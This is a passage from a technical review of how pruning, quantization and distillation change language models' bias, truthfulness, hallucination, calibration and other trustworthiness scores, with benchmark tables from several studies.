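*Debias-SparseGPT* tests pruning more widely and at lower sparsity. It mainly proposes a pruning method meant to limit bias, but it also tests ordinary pruning on nine models. The table shows the results after SparseGPT removed a quarter of the weights. For BBQ and a version of UnQover with a "not stated" option, the numbers are the percentage of questions that a model correctly declined to settle, so higher is better.

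CrowS-Pairs presents pairs of sentences that differ mainly in the group they mention, and measures how often the model assigns a higher probability to the stereotyped sentence. It has no "unknown" option. A score of 50 means no preference.

| | BBQ | UnQover | CrowS-Pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.4 → 67.1 | 30.1 → 35.6 | 61.7 → 60.6 |
| Vicuna-1.5-7B | 41.6 → 37.0 | 17.4 → 17.8 | 66.4 → 65.3 |
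| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.3 → 85.4 | 73.2 → 70.6 | 60.8 → 61.2 |
| Aya-Expanse-8B | 55.9 → 57.5 | 33.3 → 23.0 | 66.8 → 60.5 |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 71.7 → 65.1 | 35.6 → 28.3 | 60.8 → 61.1 |
| Phi-4-Mini | 82.8 → 64.2 | 39.9 → 43.4 | 58.7 → 57.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 90.8 → 89.3 | 74.0 → 79.0 | 61.3 → 61.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 90.3 → 85.4 | 66.7 → 61.8 | 60.2 → 60.8 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 37.7 → 33.0 | 27.9 → 17.7 | 66.7 → 68.1 |

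After light pruning, eight of the nine models chose "unknown" less often on BBQ. On UnQover, five chose it less often and four chose it more often, so the effect depends on the test. CrowS-Pairs scores moved by less than 1.5 points in every model except Aya, which moved closer to no preference. Light pruning therefore hardly changes how often a model prefers the stereotype when, as in CrowS-Pairs, it has no option to decline.

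Heavier pruning can also make a model look fairer than it is. Pruning Vicuna in the 2:4 pattern raised its UnQover score from 17% to 32%, close to the 33% that guessing would give. Its accuracy on the MMLU exam fell to 30%, where guessing would give 25%. The UnQover score probably improved because the model was so badly damaged that it chose answers almost at random, just as broken text can lower a toxicity score.

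These experiments used unusual calibration text, short stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences, so pruning with ordinary web text might give different results. But Mistral gave fewer "unknown" answers after pruning in both this study and the one by Rath and Maliakkal, even though they used different calibration texts.

### How pruning could affect groups unequally

A pruning method can harm one group more than another without using any information about groups. Suppose that an input to some layer has strength a on text about a particular group, which makes up a share p of the calibration data, and is inactive everywhere else. If the sample has N tokens, Wanda measures the input's strength as

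‖X_j‖₂ = a · √(pN)

With p = 1%, an input that has strength 1 when active gets the same score as one that is always active at strength 0.1, so Wanda is likely to delete the weights attached to the rarely active input. The average squared error on the group's text would then be 100 times as large as on the whole sample, because the input is inactive in the other 99% of the text.

This much follows from the formula, but it is still a hypothesis that language models contain many such inputs and that losing them causes the measured changes in bias. The dialect results give this hypothesis little support. If losing these inputs were the main cause, pruning calibrated on general web text should have widened the gap between African American and White-aligned English. Under Wanda, the ratio stayed level or fell slightly, and the one large increase came from magnitude pruning, which uses no calibration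 data.

Experiments that vary the calibration text are also hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the idea, in which each category relies only on its own separate set of weights. *Debias-SparseGPT* used its own method to prune Qwen2.5-7B, calibrating on sentences about gender, race or religion plus the same 256 chat conversations each time. Of the three, the sentences about religion gave the best UnQover score for religion, as expected, but also for race, nationality and gender.

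The calibration text clearly matters more generally. With ordinary SparseGPT in the 2:4 pattern, adding those chat conversations to the short stereotype sentences raised Qwen's UnQover score from 28% to 42% and its BBQ score from 64% to 75%. MMLU accuracy also rose, from 50% to 54%, so at least part of the benefit may have come from preserving general ability.

Rath and Maliakkal propose a different explanation, which concerns "unknown" answers more than particular groups. They suggest that the weights that help a model recognise ambiguity and withhold judgement contribute little on general text, so Wanda deletes them, as it may delete weights that refusals depend on. They did not locate any such weights. It is also unclear how their explanation fits the results for Gemma and Phi, which gave about as few stereotyped answers at 50% sparsity as before pruning.

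Pruning could affect groups unequally even if it damaged every group's text equally, because the model may be less certain about some groups than others. A small disturbance can reverse a model's choice if it only slightly prefers "unknown" to a stereotyped answer, but not if the preference is strong. Slight preferences may be more common in questions about one group than another. In *Debias-SparseGPT*, the unpruned Llama-3.1 was much less certain than Qwen2.5 about its correct UnQover answers. Llama's results also changed far more when the researchers switched from ordinary SparseGPT to their own method with the same calibration text. The researchers suggest that uncertainty explains the difference, but two models are too few to establish this. The idea could be tested within a single model by sorting questions by the unpruned model's confidence and checking whether pruning still affects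 groups differently at the same confidence level.

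## Truthfulness, hallucination and confidence

A pruned model that stops answering "unknown" may no longer detect when it lacks the knowledge to answer, which can lead to several separate failures. It may repeat a common falsehood, such as that swallowed watermelon seeds grow in the stomach. It may hallucinate, which in summarising means adding content that the source does not support. For example, one model's summary of an article about a boxer born in Bolton said he was born in Boston. Its confidence in its answers may also be too high or too low. Pruning affects these failures differently. Models with half their weights removed gave fewer true answers to misleading questions but hallucinated less when summarising a document.

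### Repeating common falsehoods

Light pruning barely changes scores on the 817 questions of TruthfulQA. Hasan and colleagues pruned the attention layers of Llama-2 Chat with Wanda and measured scores of 45.6% before pruning and 45.4%, 45.8% and 45.0% at 10%, 20% and 30% sparsity. These differences are smaller than the standard error of each score, which is about 1.7 points. But even removing 30% of the attention weights removes only about a tenth of the model's weights.

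At 50% sparsity, the scores vary widely between pruning methods. Xu and colleagues tested a 7-billion-weight Llama-2 they had fine-tuned, and counted answers that were both true and informative. The table also shows scores on MT-Bench, a conversation test that GPT-4 marks out of 10.

| | TruthfulQA | MT-Bench | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unpruned | 57.7% | 5.93 | 48.8% |
| Magnitude, 50% | 30.5% | 2.68 | 31.1% |
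| Wanda, 50% | 41.9% | 3.86 | 36.7% |
| SparseGPT, 50% | 57.5% | 4.12 | 39.6% |
| Magnitude, 4:8 | 37.5% | 2.14 | 28.2% |
| Wanda, 4:8 | 48.8% | 2.40 | 30.2% |
| SparseGPT, 4:8 | 36.7% | 3.09 | 33.1% |

SparseGPT seems to preserve truthfulness completely at 50% sparsity, but it loses 21 points in the 4:8 pattern, which deletes the same number of weights. Magnitude pruning and Wanda score about seven points higher in the 4:8 pattern, although the models are worse at everything else in the table. A stable measure of truthfulness would be unlikely to behave like this.

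Other results from the same study add to the doubt. The original release of this model, Tülu-2-7B, scores 32.3%, 25 points below the researchers' own version, although it scores seven points higher on MMLU. The order of pruning and fine-tuning also has a strange effect. When Xu and colleagues pruned Llama-2 with SparseGPT before fine-tuning it, the model conversed better than when they pruned it after fine-tuning (5.18 against 4.12 on MT-Bench), but it scored lower on TruthfulQA (36.5% against 57.5%).

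One possible reason is that evasive answers do not count as informative. A small change in a model's tendency to give definite answers could therefore change the scores of many answers, even if the information stored in the model stayed the same.

Separate figures for truth and informativeness are easier to interpret. *Pruning Weights but Not Truth* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to judge the two qualities separately before and after Wanda removed half the weights. The last column shows how often the model gave the best answer the highest probability in the multiple-choice version.

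| | True | Informative | Best answer ranked first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-13B Chat | 67.8% → 60.1% | 57.5% → 50.3% | 33.5% → 24.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B Instruct | 60.1% → 55.1% | 27.5% → 23.7% | 38.6% → 29.2% |

Every score fell in both models, so the pruned models did not simply become more cautious. Compared with the single combined score, these separate scores are better evidence that removing 50% of the weights with Wanda makes models less truthful, by five to eight points on open-ended questions.

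Fu and colleagues also multiply the two rates to get a combined score, which is 0.601 × 0.275 = 16.5% for the unpruned Llama-3.1. This product equals the share of answers that are both true and informative only if the two qualities are unrelated. They probably are not, because the prompt instructed the model to reply "I have no comment" unless it was certain, and such replies are true but uninformative. The real share could be anywhere from zero to 27.5%.

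The multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA has its own weakness, because scores can improve as a model loses knowledge. *Fragile Knowledge, Robust Instruction-Following* (2025) reports that progressively narrowing the feed-forward layers of Llama-3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters lowered their MMLU scores and raised the share of probability they gave to TruthfulQA's true answers.

A hypothetical question with three true and four false answers shows how this could happen. A model that has learned a misconception about the subject might put only 30% of its probability on the true answers. If pruning makes it forget the subject, including the misconception, it can no longer tell the answers apart. It then spreads its probability evenly and puts 3/7, or 43%, on the true answers, so its score rises. A higher score after pruning is therefore evidence of greater honesty only if the model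 has also kept its knowledge.

### Signals of truth inside a pruned model

A model can state something false while its internal state still distinguishes true statements from false ones. Researchers have used this to build small classifiers, called probes, that predict from the internal state whether a statement is true. Fu and colleagues asked whether probes still work after pruning, since someone running a compressed model on a small device could use one to flag output that may be false.

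They started with six sets of short statements about city locations, Spanish translations, chemical symbols, animal classes, inventors' home countries and assorted scientific facts. They then negated every statement to make six more sets. For example, "The Spanish word 'dos' means 'enemy'" is false, and becomes true when "means" is changed to "does not mean".

The researchers gave the model each statement and recorded its internal state at the last token in one layer. They trained a probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth. Without a held-out topic, a probe could score well by learning something specific to cities, for example, rather than a general signal of truth.

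To choose the layer, they calculated how well each one separates the two kinds of statement:

separability = variance between the two group averages / variance within the groups

Suppose one number in the internal state averages 3 for true statements and 1 for false ones, and each group has a variance of 4. Each average lies 1 away from the midpoint, so the variance between the groups is 1, and the ratio of between-group to within-group variance is 1/4. Fu and colleagues averaged this ratio over all the numbers in a layer's state. In Llama-3.1-8B, it peaked between layers 10 and 15 at every sparsity, so they used layer 12. Pruning lowered the peak moderately up to 50% sparsity and severely at 65%.

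The table shows the probes' average accuracy over the twelve sets, where guessing would give about 50%. All the pruned models have 50% sparsity, with web text as the calibration data. The last three columns show results for pruning methods that treat layers differently.

| Probe | Unpruned | Wanda | Separability rule | OWL | TPLO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | 90.1% | 77.8% | 77.5% | 79.9% | 80.8% |
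| Difference of averages | 90.2% | 74.9% | 74.2% | 78.0% | 79.3% |
| Contrast-consistent search | 82.2% | 55.2% | 54.9% | 57.3% | 60.2% |
| Truth and polarity | 93.2% | 85.6% | 84.4% | 87.8% | 87.9% |

Contrast-consistent search looks for a direction in the model's activations that classifies a statement and its opposite consistently. After pruning with Wanda, it did little better than guessing. The truth-and-polarity probe, which accounts for whether a statement is negated, lost only about eight points. Much of the information therefore survived pruning, but in a form that some probes could no longer detect.

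The remaining losses may occur because pruning removed some of the facts being tested. If a pruned model no longer stores which country Bhopal is in, no probe could recover the answer. The same pruning also reduced general ability, cutting Llama-3.1's accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions, from 82.5% to 60.5%. Testing the probes only on facts that the pruned model still answers correctly would distinguish lost knowledge from a lost signal of truth.

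Fu and colleagues call this lie detection, but the model only read statements from ready-made lists. A probe that works on such statements might not work on falsehoods that the model generates.

### Moving sparsity between layers

Wanda removes the same share of weights from every layer. The middle layers separate true from false best, so Fu and colleagues first tried pruning them less and the others more. Their separability rule made a layer's sparsity proportional to 1 minus its share of the total separability, and kept every layer's sparsity close to 50%. All four probes did slightly worse than with plain Wanda.

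They traced the failure to the early layers. An older method, OWL, prunes a layer less if many of its weights have Wanda scores far above the layer's average (five times the average, in this study). OWL pruned the first ten layers fairly evenly, whereas the separability rule had pruned the earliest ones heavily. This explanation makes sense because layer 12 depends on the output of the layers before it.

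Their final method, TPLO (Truthful Pruning aligned by Layer-wise Outliers), combines the two allocations. An invented model with four layers and a target of 50% shows the steps:

1. The separability rule sets the sparsities to 60%, 60%, 40% and 40%.
2. TPLO replaces the values for the early layers with OWL's. If those are 48% and 48%, the list becomes 48%, 48%, 40% and 40%.
3. The average is now 44%, so TPLO adds six points to every layer, giving 54%, 54%, 46% and 46%.

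In Llama-3.1, TPLO used OWL's values for the first ten layers. It raised probe accuracy by two to five points over Wanda, reaching a high of 88.7% for the truth-and-polarity probe with a different calibration text. Most of this gain came from OWL, which is unrelated to truth. TPLO added between 0.1 and 2.9 points to OWL's accuracy, but in Llama-2-13B the truth-and-polarity probe was more accurate with OWL alone (88.4% against 87.2%).

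The effect on what the models wrote was small. With TPLO and web text, 57.0% of Llama-3.1's TruthfulQA answers were true, compared with 55.1% under Wanda. For Llama-2-13B, the figures were 60.7% and 60.1%.

Both models scored about a point higher when half of the calibration data consisted of TruthfulQA questions and answers that GPT-4o had expanded into longer passages. But this test is not independent, because the calibration data included material from the benchmark. DoLa, which chooses each word by comparing the predictions of different layers, helped Llama-3.1 more. It raised the Wanda-pruned version's share of true answers from 55.1% to 59.2% and its share of informative answers from 23.7% to 33.7%.

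### Inventing content in summaries

Pruned models seem to hallucinate less when they summarise a document. In *Investigating Hallucinations in Pruned Large Language Models for Abstractive Summarization*, Chrysostomou, Zhao and colleagues (2023) had five models summarise 1,183 documents, mostly news stories, with some contract clauses and clinical trial reports. They pruned each model to 50% sparsity with Wanda and SparseGPT, both without restrictions on which weights were removed and in the 2:4 pattern. They left out magnitude pruning and two other models because pruning damaged the language too much, so the results cover only models that could still write.

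One of their measures, SummaC, uses a separate model to rate how strongly each sentence of the document supports each sentence of the summary. It then averages the highest rating for each summary sentence. The researchers divided the original model's score by the pruned model's. For example, if the highest ratings are 0.9 and 0.3 for the two sentences of the original model's summary, and 0.9 and 0.7 for the pruned model's, the ratio is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. A ratio below 1 means the pruned model's summary stays closer to the document than the original model's does.

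| | SparseGPT, 50% | SparseGPT, 2:4 | Wanda, 50% | Wanda, 2:4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| OPT-IML-30B | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The pruned model did significantly better in 284 of 300 comparisons, counting those that used a second version of SummaC and an unrelated measure based on word probabilities. The improvements were smaller on the word-probability measure. Apparent hallucination also decreased as pruning increased. For Llama-2-13B pruned with Wanda, the ratio was 0.98 at 10% sparsity, 0.90 at 30% and 0.73 at 50%.

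Automatic measures of this kind favour copying, since a sentence copied from the document is fully supported by it. The human comparison is therefore more informative. Two people read 100 news articles, each with a summary from the original model and one from a version pruned by SparseGPT in the 2:4 pattern. A third person settled disagreements. They did not know which summary was which. The table shows how often they picked each model's summary; the remaining cases were ties.

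| | Llama-2-7B: original | Pruned | Mistral-7B: original | Pruned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More hallucination | 31 | 14 | 12 | 10 |
| More missing information | 5 | 18 | 9 | 13 |
| More repetition | 0 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Closer to the article's meaning | 28 | 21 | 31 | 23 |

For Llama-2, a split as uneven as 31 to 14 would arise by chance less than 2% of the time, so the reduction is probably real. Mistral showed no sign of a reduction. Chrysostomou and colleagues chose these two models because they showed the largest and smallest benefits on the automatic measures. But the pruned Llama-2 also left out important information more often, and readers found its summaries no closer to the article overall.

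The researchers think that pruning removes facts stored in the weights, which forces the model to rely on the source document. In support, they found that summaries sharing more wording with the source had lower hallucination scores. Models pruned in the 2:4 pattern also produced summaries that shared more wording with the source than those from unrestricted pruning in 114 of 150 comparisons.

Copying cannot fully explain the improvement in hallucination scores, though. In the Llama-2 models, the scores improved throughout, but shared wording fell as sparsity rose to 30% and only then increased. The pruned models may have made fewer errors up to 30% sparsity because they wrote simpler sentences or attempted fewer details.

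These results should not carry over to questions that a model answers from memory, such as those in TruthfulQA. Unlike summarisation tasks, these questions come without a document that can supply facts the model has lost.

### Confidence after pruning

Pruning can spoil a model's confidence without changing any of its answers. On a yes/no question, the model's confidence depends on the gap g between its raw scores for the two options:

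confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−g))

Suppose a model answers 200 such questions, always with a gap of 1.1, and gets 150 right. Its confidence and accuracy are both 75%, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. If pruning doubles every gap to 2.2, the model gives the same answers, but its confidence rises to 90% and its ECE to 0.15. If pruning instead shrinks every gap to 0.4, the answers are again the same, but confidence falls to 60% and the ECE is also 0.15. Accuracy stays at 75% in both cases, so it does not reveal the change in calibration, and ECE alone does not show whether the model has become overconfident or underconfident.

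Studies of image recognition have long found that pruning worsens calibration. *Uncovering the Hidden Cost of Model Compression* (2023) reports that expected calibration error (ECE) rose with sparsity when researchers adapted pruned image classifiers to new tasks. Quantization, even to 2 bits, kept ECE level or lowered it.

For language models, there is little evidence on pruning, and less than on quantization. The most thorough measurements come from removing whole attention layers rather than single weights. In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026) removed up to 16 attention layers from five models, one at a time, starting with those that changed their input least. They measured ECE on eight datasets covering multiple-choice questions, the sentiment of reviews and tweets, and whether one text supports another.

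Accuracy often changed little at first as attention layers were removed. Llama-3-8B answered 80.6% of easy science questions correctly after losing eight of its 32 attention layers, compared with 81.5% before. Calibration generally worsened as more layers were removed, in 31 of the 40 combinations of model and dataset. It worsened on all eight datasets for Llama-2-7B and on seven for both Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, but on only five for Qwen-3-4B and four for Qwen-3-8B. These counts do not show how much calibration worsened.

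The Qwen models became better calibrated on sentiment after pruning, but Tropeano and colleagues suspect that this was not a real improvement. Suppose all of a model's answers fall into one confidence bin. If the model is 90% accurate and 98% confident, its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.08. If pruning reduces it to 52% accuracy and 55% confidence, its ECE falls to 0.03, even though it is now barely better than chance. Something similar could plausibly have happened to Qwen-3-4B, whose accuracy on film reviews fell from 90% to 51% after it lost 16 attention layers.

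Removing layers also made calibration rise and fall erratically, in ways that accuracy did not match. This happened in all 25 combinations without multiple-choice questions, but in only five of the 15 with them. The researchers think that answers only a word or so long are more sensitive to noise, because longer answers average it out. However, accuracy was also erratic on some of these tasks. Llama-3's accuracy in classifying the sentiment of tweets rose from 52% to 62% with eight layers removed, then fell to 40% with twelve removed. Each task also used only one prompt wording, so another wording might have given a different pattern.

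Tropeano and colleagues knew of no study that compared pruning methods on calibration, and they warn that Wanda and SparseGPT may behave differently. Dhoka and colleagues list expected calibration error on MMLU as a secondary measure but report no values for it. Values for Llama-3.2-1B would be hard to interpret anyway, because its accuracy after pruning was no better than guessing.

### Uncertainty as a list of possible answers

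Conformal prediction is another way to measure uncertainty. The model returns a list of possible answers that contains the right one at least 90% of the time, and a confident model can keep the list short. *Calibration-Preserving Pruning* (Shihab, Habib and Mondal, 2026) applied this method to Qwen2.5-1.5B after Wanda or SparseGPT had removed half of its weights. It is one of the few measurements of uncertainty under ordinary weight pruning.

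The method needs a set of labelled examples that played no part in the pruning. For each example, one calculates

s = −log(probability of the correct label)

and sorts the results. With 1,024 examples, the cutoff is the 923rd smallest value. For a new text, the list includes every label whose s is at or below the cutoff. If the cutoff corresponds to a probability of 5%, and four labels have probabilities of 60%, 30%, 7% and 3%, the list contains the first three.

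The 90% guarantee holds for any model, however badly damaged, provided that new texts resemble the examples, but a damaged model needs longer lists to meet it. On DBpedia-14, which involves sorting texts into 14 topics, the average list had 11.2 labels after Wanda and 10.1 after SparseGPT. Random lists averaging 12.6 topics would also reach 90%, so these lists are nearly useless. The figures compare pruned models with one another, so they do not by themselves show how much of the uncertainty pruning caused.

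Adjusting the confidence after pruning does not solve this problem. The usual correction, temperature scaling, divides all of a model's raw scores by one number. This can correct general overconfidence, but it does not change the order of the labels. If pruning has made two topics look equally likely for every text, dividing their scores by the same number leaves them equally likely.

Shihab and colleagues therefore changed the importance score. They added a term that estimates how much deleting a weight W would disturb s:

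I(W) = average of (W · ∂s/∂W)²

This is the same product that Orgad and colleagues used to find weights associated with harmful answers, but squaring it removes the sign. The method normalises this term and the ordinary pruning score, then combines them in a proportion chosen using separate examples. The table shows the average list length at 50% sparsity.

| | Wanda | With the new term | SparseGPT | With the new term |
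| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DBpedia-14 (14 labels) | 11.2 | 9.0 | 10.1 | 8.6 |
| Banking77 (77 labels) | 39.8 | 34.2 | 36.7 | 32.1 |
| CLINC150 (150 labels) | 73.4 | 64.8 | 68.9 | 61.7 |

Accuracy rose in five of the six comparisons and fell from 31.0% to 29.5% in the sixth, Wanda on DBpedia-14. But much of the benefit seems to come simply from using labelled examples of the task. Combining Wanda with SNIP, the older score based on the same gradients, gave lists of 9.2 labels on DBpedia-14, which Shihab and colleagues could not distinguish statistically from 9.0. A version that concentrated on labels near the cutoff produced shorter lists, with 8.4 labels for Wanda and 7.8 for SparseGPT, but lost some accuracy and took more computing time.

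All of these tasks have a fixed list of labels, so the method would need considerable changes to measure a pruned chatbot's confidence in a paragraph it has written.

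## How pruning compares with quantization and distillation

Developers can shrink a language model by pruning it, storing its weights with fewer bits (quantization), or training a smaller model to imitate it (distillation). Most head-to-head studies recommend quantization. The evidence supports that advice well for general ability and for robustness to noisy or unusual input. It is much weaker for refusals and social bias, where the result depends on the model, the quantization format and how researchers score the answers.

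### Rounding, deleting and imitating

Quantization rounds each weight to the nearest point on a grid. In the simplest version, with b bits per weight, the distance between grid points is

step = largest |W| / (2^(b−1) − 1)

so there are 127 steps on either side of zero at 8 bits, 7 at 4 bits and 3 at 3 bits. The table applies this to the row of weights that introduced Wanda earlier, with inputs 1, 0.5, 2 and 10.

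| | Weights | Output | Storage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original, 16-bit | 0.8, −0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 2.10 | 64 bits |
| Wanda, 50% | 0.8, 0, 0, 0.1 | 1.80 | 36 bits |
| 8-bit | 0.800, −0.598, 0.302, 0.101 | 2.11 | 32 bits |
| 4-bit | 0.800, −0.571, 0.343, 0.114 | 2.34 | 16 bits |
| 3-bit | 0.800, −0.533, 0.267, 0 | 1.07 | 12 bits |

(The pruned row needs four extra bits to record which weights remain. The quantized rows also need the step size, but many weights can share one.)

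People call both 50% sparsity and 8-bit storage "50% compression", but in this example pruning changes the output by 0.30 and 8-bit rounding changes it by 0.01. Rounding to 4 bits changes it by 0.24, which is close to the error from pruning, but takes less than half the space that pruning does. At 3 bits the smallest weight rounds to zero, so very coarse rounding deletes small weights much as magnitude pruning does.

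The same pattern holds for many weights at once. Suppose they follow a bell curve whose largest value lies four standard deviations from zero. Deleting the half closest to zero causes an average squared error of 0.071 times the variance. Rounding causes an error of about step²/12, or 0.00008 times the variance at 8 bits, 0.027 at 4 bits and 0.15 at 3 bits. Practical methods reduce these errors. GPTQ adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for rounding, as SparseGPT does for deletion, and AWQ protects weights attached to strong inputs. *Pruning vs Quantization* (Kuzmin, Nagel and colleagues, 2023) found quantization more accurate in most of its experiments, with pruning ahead only in some cases of very high compression.

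*The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) proposes that the rounding in quantization shifts a model's refusals gradually, while magnitude pruning changes them abruptly because it removes small weights added by safety training. But even a small shift can change whether a model refuses when the decision is close. In one of the paper's examples, Qwen2.5-1.5B refused to write a phishing template at 16 bits but wrote one at 4 bits.

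Distillation trains a smaller "student" on the outputs of a larger "teacher". The student may learn from the teacher's written answers or from its probabilities. In the second case, training minimises

Σ_i p_i · log(p_i / q_i)

where p_i and q_i are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token i. If the teacher starts a refusal with 90% probability and the student with 50%, the loss (treating everything else as one alternative) is 0.37, and it falls to zero when they agree. The student gets this correction only if the training text includes requests that the teacher refuses. Distilling on ordinary text leaves the same gap as pruning with ordinary calibration data.

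### Matching the amount of compression

On real hardware, the three methods save different things. von Rad and colleagues measured them on Llama-3.1-8B.

| | File size | Memory in use | Tokens per second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 14.96 GB | 20.39 GB | 41,498 |
| Wanda, 50% | 14.96 GB | 20.39 GB | 42,337 |
| Wanda, 2:4 | 14.96 GB | 20.39 GB | 71,194 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 5.40 GB | 10.53 GB | 41,562 |
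| SmoothQuant, 8-bit | 8.50 GB | 20.30 GB | 55,109 |
| Minitron-Width, distilled | 8.50 GB | 13.67 GB | 68,595 |

The pruned files did not shrink, because the ordinary file format stores a zero in as many bits as any other number. 4-bit storage is the obvious choice for saving memory, while 2:4 pruning offers more speed. "Safer at the same compression" is therefore ambiguous unless one specifies whether the methods are matched on number of weights, file size, memory or speed.

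*Half the Experts, All the Code* (2026) compares pruning with quantization under a fixed memory budget, but only on coding. It uses Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. The full model stored at 3 bits took 17.1 GB, and a version with some experts removed and the rest stored at 8 bits took 19.75 GB. The 3-bit model scored 4.8 points higher on one coding test and matched the pruned model on another. None of the trustworthiness comparisons below matches file sizes in this way.

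### The 2024 comparison

Hong, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding Compressed Trust*, made the first broad comparison. They compressed the 13-billion-weight versions of Llama-2, Llama-2 Chat and Vicuna. They pruned the models with the magnitude, SparseGPT and Wanda methods, all in the 2:4 pattern, and quantized them to 8 bits with GPTQ and AWQ. They scored each model from 0 to 100 on MMLU and on eight aspects of trustworthiness: stereotypes, toxicity, privacy, fairness, ethics and three kinds of robustness.

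Hong and colleagues found that the 8-bit models lost less than three points on every measure. The pruned models lost more than five points on at least three aspects, although Vicuna's fairness score improved significantly. Xu and colleagues likewise found that at about 50% compression, quantization mostly preserved bias and toxicity levels while pruning did not. However, Hong and colleagues tested pruning only in the 2:4 pattern, which usually does more damage than unrestricted pruning at the same sparsity.

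Llama-2 Chat was then quantized further. At 4 bits, it either improved or stayed within five points of the original on every aspect. Its ethics score rose from 54.1 to 76.3 with GPTQ and to 62.8 with AWQ. Changing the calibration data could move the GPTQ model's ethics score by more than five points, much less than the 22-point gain.

Some gains were less meaningful. In the fairness test, the model had to predict people's incomes, and the 8-bit model scored better because it declined to answer more than half the questions, about men and women alike. The scoring rule counted that as fair, though the model was useless for the task.

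When quantized to 3 bits with GPTQ, the model lost about 50 points on toxicity and 30 on unusual input, but only about eight on MMLU. It had stopped following instructions, including the instruction to avoid toxic content. Its score on MT-Bench, the conversation test marked out of 10, fell from 7.00 to 2.89, compared with 6.42 for AWQ. A developer who checked only MMLU would have missed most of this damage, but a conversation test would have exposed it.

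### Results by dimension in 2026

von Rad and colleagues compared newer models on 30 datasets. The table gives the percentage of the original model's score that each compressed version kept, so values above 100 are improvements. All the pruned versions have 50% sparsity with no fixed pattern.

| | Truthfulness | Safety | Fairness | Robustness | Privacy | Ethics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
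| **Llama-3.1-8B** | | | | | | |
| Wanda | 89 | 101 | 85 | 84 | 95 | 89 |
| SparseGPT | 92 | 101 | 71 | 93 | 82 | 96 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 91 | 98 | 68 | 99 | 96 | 100 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 93 | 84 | 77 | 97 | 92 | 99 |
| SmoothQuant, 8-bit | 91 | 102 | 70 | 98 | 88 | 96 |
| Minitron-Width | 54 | 84 | 75 | 79 | 70 | 86 |
| **Qwen2.5-7B** | | | | | | |
| Wanda | 94 | 77 | 58 | 97 | 108 | 98 |
| SparseGPT | 97 | 78 | 67 | 96 | 105 | 100 |
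| AWQ, 4-bit | 93 | 93 | 103 | 102 | 102 | 100 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 94 | 87 | 72 | 103 | 94 | 100 |
| SmoothQuant, 8-bit | 95 | 96 | 67 | 104 | 103 | 100 |
| Low-Rank Clone | 96 | 72 | 124 | 102 | 95 | 95 |

Quantization clearly preserved robustness better than pruning in both models. On multi-step reasoning, the quantized Llamas kept 81 to 88% of the original model's score, while the pruned ones kept 40 to 48%.

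Pruning matched or beat quantization on several other measures. SparseGPT preserved truthfulness about as well as any quantization method on Llama and slightly better on Qwen. Wanda kept more of Llama's fairness score than all three quantization methods, and both pruned Qwens improved on privacy. On safety, the pruned Llamas scored far above the GPTQ version, but the pruned Qwens scored below every quantized one. The safety scores are the least reliable because they average in the unreliable jailbreak scores discussed earlier and hide the drop in Llama's refusals of misuse requests.

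Lin and colleagues also recommend quantization, but they did not test refusals or truthfulness. Only Qwen2.5-7B appears in both their pruning and quantization tables, so their recommendation is based on one direct comparison.

| Qwen2.5-7B | Ethics | Privacy | Robustness | Fairness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 83.8 | 41.5 | 67.1 | 28.3 |
| SparseGPT, no fixed pattern | 84.3 | 44.2 | 58.6 | 29.5 |
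| Wanda, no fixed pattern | 84.4 | 38.4 | 61.0 | 28.8 |
| SparseGPT, 2:4 | 82.1 | 40.4 | 53.4 | 30.7 |
| Wanda, 2:4 | 82.2 | 39.5 | 56.5 | 29.9 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 83.8 | 39.0 | 67.7 | 28.7 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 83.9 | 40.2 | 68.1 | 29.2 |

The clear difference is again in robustness, where pruning lowered scores by 6 to 14 points and quantization did not lower them. The methods scored about equally on the other measures, and SparseGPT without a fixed pattern had the best privacy score.

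An average score can hide severe damage. Llama-3.1-8B pruned by Wanda in the 2:4 pattern lost 22 points on ethics and 24 on robustness, but its fairness score doubled from 36 to 72, so its overall average fell by only four points. A model this damaged may well look fair because it answers more randomly, as some pruned models did on the bias tests. In *LLMCBench* (2024), an earlier benchmark of compression methods, the trustworthiness score is the root mean square of robustness and truthfulness alone. A model that kept 60% of its robustness and all its truthfulness would score 82%, and refusing fewer harmful requests would not lower its score.

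Small models tolerate rounding less well. Storing Qwen2.5-0.5B at 4 bits with AWQ cost eight points on ethics and nine on robustness.

For models trained to reason at length, *On the Efficiency-Safety Dilemma in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also finds that quantization keeps safety and reasoning closest to the original model's, followed by pruning. Compressing the KV cache, the model's stored record of earlier tokens, appeared to improve safety the most but also damaged reasoning the most.

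### Distilled models

Distillation gives the least predictable results. The Minitron models in von Rad and colleagues' study were made by removing about half of Llama-3.1-8B's weights and training what remained on the original model's outputs. On most measures, they kept less of the original's performance than the quantized models did. Low-Rank Clone, a similar method applied to Qwen, had the best fairness score of any version but the worst safety score. Distillation also takes much longer than pruning. The researchers estimate that Minitron requires at least 120 hours of training on a large cluster, whereas pruning with Wanda took 41 seconds.

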